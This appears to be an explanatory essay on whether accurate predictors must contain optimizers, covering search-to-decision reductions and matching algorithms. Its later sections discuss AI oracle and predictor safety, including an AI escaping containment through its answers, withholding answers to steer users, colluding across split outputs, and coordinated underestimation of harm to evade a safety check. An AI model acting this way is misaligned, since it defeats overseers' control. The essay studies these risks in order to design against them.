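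*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, compared models' stated forecasts of their own success with their actual results. All the models were overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. On tasks with many steps, where the models could revise their forecasts as they worked, several of the leading models became more overconfident as the attempt went on. When failure carried a penalty, the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, but their results suffered because those forecasts were too high.

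## Whether a predictor of results must contain an optimizer

NeuroSAT, trained only to forecast whether formulas are satisfiable, learned to find satisfying assignments. Search-to-decision reductions seem to give a general reason to expect this of any good predictor. The argument runs:

1. The predictor is accurate about results.
2. It stays accurate on restricted instances, in which some choices have already been made.
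3. The reduction is cheap, so it needs few queries and little work between them.
4. Therefore, the predictor and a short loop that queries it can together match the optimizer.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. The remaining questions are when those three premises are true and what the conclusion implies about the predictor.

### When the premises hold

In the first premise, "accurate" must mean accurate enough for the particular loop. One wrong "yes" can ruin a search for a satisfying assignment. In another search, forecasts that were each off by a single clause led to an assignment that satisfied only half of a formula's clauses. But the PCP theorem lets a search work with quite rough estimates of MAX-3SAT scores, if the predictor can handle the translated formulas.

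The second premise fails for most forecasts that people make about competent agents. Suppose an investor uses drug companies' budgets and past successes to predict which ones will bring a treatment to market, and she is right nine times out of ten. A chemist who wanted to design a drug with her help would have to ask whether a company would succeed if it started from one molecule or another. The company's budget and record are the same in both cases, so her forecast would be too. Her accuracy about companies as they are is no evidence that she could answer such questions. The chess network that played from win probabilities came much closer to meeting the premise, because its training data included a separate evaluation for every legal move.

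As for the third premise, suppose a predictor reports whether a theorem has a proof of at most 2,000 symbols that begins in a given way. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, each symbol takes six bits, so finding the proof takes about 12,000 questions. At one second per question, that is three hours and twenty minutes. At one month per question, it is a thousand years. Outside mathematics and games, asking how a plan would turn out after its first step also requires a model of the world, in order to describe the situation that step would lead to.

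The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together. The forecasts that need the least computation, such as the formula for tour lengths, ignore individual choices. Simulation accounts for every choice, but each query requires a full run of the optimizer.

### What follows about the predictor

People draw three conclusions from this argument: that the predictor needs about as much computation as the optimizer, that someone can turn it into an optimizer by querying it, and that it already runs a search internally. A reduction can support only the first two.

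As with rollouts, the optimizer's speed limits how quickly the forecasts can be made. If nothing finds the 2,000-symbol proof in less than a month, the 12,000 forecasts must take at least about a month in total. Theorists would call a forecast and the search comparable even if the forecast is 12,000 times faster, because their times differ only by a polynomial factor. For a real agent, it is hard to show that no faster method exists, and the limit applies only to the time spent answering, not to the computation used in training.

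The claim that someone can turn the predictor into an optimizer restates the fourth statement, which is about the predictor and the loop together. Someone has to write the loop, decide what to ask for and act on the result, but the predictor itself need not change.

A reduction uses only the predictor's answers, so we can't infer from it how the predictor produces them. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, and a table can list the result of perfect play from each. A player who always moves to the position with the best entry never loses. The table therefore meets all three premises, yet looking up an entry involves no search, although compiling the table did. A program that works out each entry when asked, by trying all continuations, would give the same answers, so the player couldn't tell from them whether she was using the program or the table.

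A table for chess would be far too large, so a predictor of manageable size has to calculate its answers. But it need not do so by searching for a solution.

### Detecting a matching without finding one

Suppose Ann and Ben have to do two jobs, one each, and each of them can do only certain jobs. An assignment that gives everyone a job they can do, with no job left over, is called a perfect matching. In 1979 László Lovász published a test that detects whether one exists. Write a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each job. Put a separate variable wherever the person can do the job, and 0 elsewhere. If Ann's row is (a, b) and Ben's is (c, d), the determinant is

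ad − bc.

The product ad stands for the matching in which Ann does the first job and Ben the second, and bc stands for the matching in which they swap jobs. If Ben can't do the second job, d is 0 and only −bc remains. If neither can do the second job, b and d are both 0, so the determinant is 0 whatever a and c are. A perfect matching exists exactly when some values of the variables make the determinant nonzero.

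The test checks this without algebra by replacing the variables with random numbers. With a = 37, b = 58, c = 12 and d = 91, the determinant is 3,367 − 696 = 2,671, which proves that a matching exists. Setting every variable to 1 would give 0, because the two products cancel. With random whole numbers from 1 to 100, the products cancel at most 1% of the time, because for any a, b and c, at most one value of d makes them equal.

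*Bipartite Perfect Matching is in quasi-NC* (Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf, 2016) writes the determinant for any number of people as a sum over all perfect matchings, each with a plus or minus sign. For 1,000 people who can all do every job, the sum has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ terms. A computer can still find its value with about 300 million multiplications by subtracting multiples of some rows from others. None of these steps builds a matching, and the final number doesn't identify one.

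Anyone can find a matching by querying the test about one person–job pair at a time, as the salesman did with his roads. Testing all the pairs at once is harder, because there may be several matchings. *Matching is as Easy as the Decision Problem, in the NC Model* (2019) traces the fast parallel test to Lovász's work and to an earlier parallel method for determinants. Gurjar, Oki and Raj point out in *Fractional Linear Matroid Matching is in quasi-NC* (2024) that fast parallel algorithms for finding a matching came some years later, first from Karp, Upfal and Wigderson and then from Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani.

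The second group gave every allowed pair a random weight w and put 2ʷ in the matrix. With m allowed pairs and weights from 1 to 2m, the probability that only one matching has the lowest total weight is at least 1/2. Suppose the weights are 1 and 2 in Ann's row and 3 and 1 in Ben's. The matrix entries are 2, 4, 8 and 2, and the lightest matching has weight 1 + 1 = 2.

| Pair removed | Determinant | Largest power of 2 that divides it | Pair in the lightest matching? |
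|---|---|---|---|
| none | −28 | 4 | |
| Ann, first job | −32 | 32 | yes |
| Ann, second job | 4 | 4 | no |
| Ben, first job | 4 | 4 | no |
| Ben, second job | −32 | 32 | yes |

The power of 2 in the first row is 4, or 2², so the lightest matching has weight 2. This power rises only when the removed pair belongs to that matching. All five determinants can be computed at the same time, and together they show who should do which job. *The Matching Problem in General Graphs is in Quasi-NC* (2017) describes the same method for networks that don't divide into people and jobs.

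A fast parallel test again came before a fast parallel search for a generalization called fractional linear matroid matching. Taihei Oki and Tasuku Soma found a search-to-decision reduction for this problem in 2023, but Gurjar and colleagues report that nobody saw how to run the reduction in parallel. Gurjar's group instead found a parallel search algorithm by isolating a single solution.

However, Jack Edmonds showed in 1965 how to find a perfect matching in polynomial time, so a predictor could feasibly construct one. Lovász's test shows that a reduction doesn't imply an internal search, but it doesn't show that a good predictor for an NP-hard problem could work without one.

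For the NP-hard problem of round tours, there is at least a slow method that never constructs a tour. Take four cities with a road between every two. There are 21 walks of four steps that start and end at A. For each of the other three cities, 6 of these walks avoid it, for each pair of those cities, 1 walk avoids both, and no walk avoids all three. By inclusion and exclusion,

21 − 3 × 6 + 3 × 1 − 0 = 6

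walks visit every city, which are the three round tours in both directions. To count the walks, it is enough to keep track of how many have reached each city after each step. With twenty cities, this has to be done for about half a million sets of cities to avoid. One could call that a search, though not a search through tours, and it still takes exponential time. It leaves open whether a fast predictor that is right on most instances would have to look for solutions.

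### Arguments about predictors of text and plans

Much of the debate in AI alignment concerns predictors that output more than a result. If a predictor outputs the moves themselves, no loop is needed to find them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that GPTs, the language models behind ChatGPT, are predictors and not imitators. He was answering the claim that models trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 83 by 97 and then write "8,051, 83, 97". A model that predicts this line from left to right has to factor 8,051 to get the next two numbers. No known method can factor a 600-digit number of this kind fast enough on an ordinary computer.

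This argument is about predicting text, and here the text contains the witness, which is the pair of factors. Predicting only that the line will end with two correct factors requires no factoring.

Several people replied that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals little about what training will produce. One imagined rock–paper–scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a network that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to do that. Another pointed out that a model with limited computation would use it where it reduces errors most, and probably wouldn't use it to reconstruct how somebody came up with a list of random numbers. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. The objection and his answer both seem right, and both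 also apply to predicting results. A perfect predictor for SAT would be extraordinarily powerful, but a trained one may stop improving at whatever accuracy simple statistics allow.

Another reply concerns where a model does its most useful reasoning. To forecast how a news story will end, a model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning steps. The search then happens at least partly in the predicted text, where people can read it, rather than inside the network.

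In 2016, Jessica Taylor discussed a more specific suggestion, which she attributed to Nate Soares. Simulating a person's brain in physical detail would take too much computation, so a system that predicts the person's plans might instead infer what the person wants and use its own planning abilities to work towards the same goal. A commenter objected that an approximate model of the person would be enough, just as a system can predict the weather without a special faculty for weather. Taylor agreed that pattern recognition might be enough to predict a minute of human thought, but said that to predict what someone will conclude after two weeks of work on a problem, the system would also have to decide which thoughts are worth pursuing, and would then be at least as good a planner as the person. She wasn't completely convinced by the argument. She also worried that such a system might be good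 at planning but mediocre at inferring goals, and would occasionally output a competent plan for the wrong goal.

Taylor's argument is about predicting plans and answers. How far it applies to predicting results depends on how much information the forecast must give. If a mathematician is calculating a number, predicting that number may require solving her problem. Her record on similar problems may be enough to predict whether she will get it right. But her record no longer helps if the predictor has to distinguish between two problems that look alike, only one of which she can solve. NeuroSAT faced this kind of task, with formulas that differed in a single literal.

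Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat language models as predictors of what a set of "cameras" will show, where a camera is any process that turns the world into training data. They discuss planning with such a predictor by always choosing the action with the best forecast. If the forecast is for the number of happy people on camera, the chosen action may only make people look happy on camera, because this method optimizes what the cameras show, whether or not it is accurate.

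Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a model that predicts people's writing well probably has the machinery for long-term optimization, because people plan for the long term. The model may use this machinery only to predict, but further training could repurpose it, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the effects of its outputs. They nevertheless think that hidden aims are less likely in predictors than in most other models, because prediction is a simple goal to learn for a model that already represents the world. These arguments concern models that predict text, and a system that forecasts only a company's profits has less need to represent how its directors plan.

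An inner optimizer can therefore mean either a search for solutions that helps the model make its forecast or a process that selects forecasts for their effects on the world. Recent work on Scientist AI, a proposed design for a question-answering system, tries to rule out only the second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system without goals that computes the probabilities of answers, but acknowledges that the system might still become agentic through deliberate modification or unintended emergent behaviour.

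In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor can forecast agents and their actions without being an agent. Their training data distinguish "someone claimed x" from "x", so that the predictor treats the goals people express as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate. Training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, never on what happens after someone uses a prediction. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause harm despite a safety check, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards this. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, including the one that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with.

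The design includes a kind of search. To judge whether a conjecture is true, the system may generate a sketch of a proof and evaluate it. This is close to looking for a witness, but it doesn't give the system a reason to prefer one answer over another.

Bengio and colleagues also state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which software consults the predictor before a consequential action, and explicit rules determine whether the action goes ahead. Its safety depends partly on the rest of the system. If the predictor overlooks the harm in one of every 1,000 harmful actions, a program that proposes 10,000 harmful actions will get about ten of them approved. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind.

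### Systems limited to short answers

Other proposals would make a powerful question-answering system safe by allowing it only very short answers. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI locked in with a proof checker. The AI submits a proof, and the checker outputs a single bit showing whether it is correct and discards the proof. A commenter doubted that this would be useful, since the output proves only that a problem can be solved.

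But the user can get the solution one bit at a time by repeatedly asking whether any solution of a given length starts with a particular string. For a design of 10,000 bits, this takes about 10,000 questions once the length is known. Limiting the length of each answer therefore doesn't limit how much the user can learn unless the number of questions is also limited. With k one-bit answers, the user can speed up a search for a checkable design by at most a factor of 2ᵏ.

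If the user asked about each bit separately, the answers could refer to different designs. One remedy in *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* is to ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions, so that only one answer is correct. To verify a "no", which may have no witness, the post proposes interactive proofs, in which a checker asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions. In principle, these proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

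The AI then can't choose which answer to give, but it can still withhold answers, and it might do so to steer people towards questions that suit it. The post describes this as a potentially fatal obstacle. Checking the answers also doesn't protect anyone from a user who asks for a dangerous design.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, address the risk of an AI manipulating its users. They assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent system that maximizes its reward and would choose any available answer that led to its escape. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick from a fixed list, such as ten companies whose shares might do best next week. It gets a reward of 1 for naming the best company, 0 for the worst and something in between for the others.

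The system's safety depends on two assumptions. The first is that no answer on the list would lead to an escape. Designers could ensure this by estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The second is that the system maximizes only the reward for its current answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together.

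For the answers to be useful, publishing them must not change which answer is best. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company that would earn 6 without a public prediction instead earns 70% of that plus 60% of whatever profit the system publicly predicts. If the system predicts 6, the company earns 7.8. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because the company would then earn exactly that. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by rewarding the system only on the rare occasions when nobody sees its answer. It learns to predict 6, the profit when nobody reads the prediction.

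They also warn against combining short answers. Suppose designers are confident that messages of up to five bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one system for the first five bits and another for the rest. Even if each half is safe alone, nobody has shown that all 1,024 combinations are safe, and each system could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if people can verify the first half, and reward the first system for it, before they run the second. A search for a satisfying assignment can meet this condition whenever the answer is "yes", because a witness proves each "yes" separately. The condition is much harder to meet when people can judge the first half of a plan only after seeing the second.
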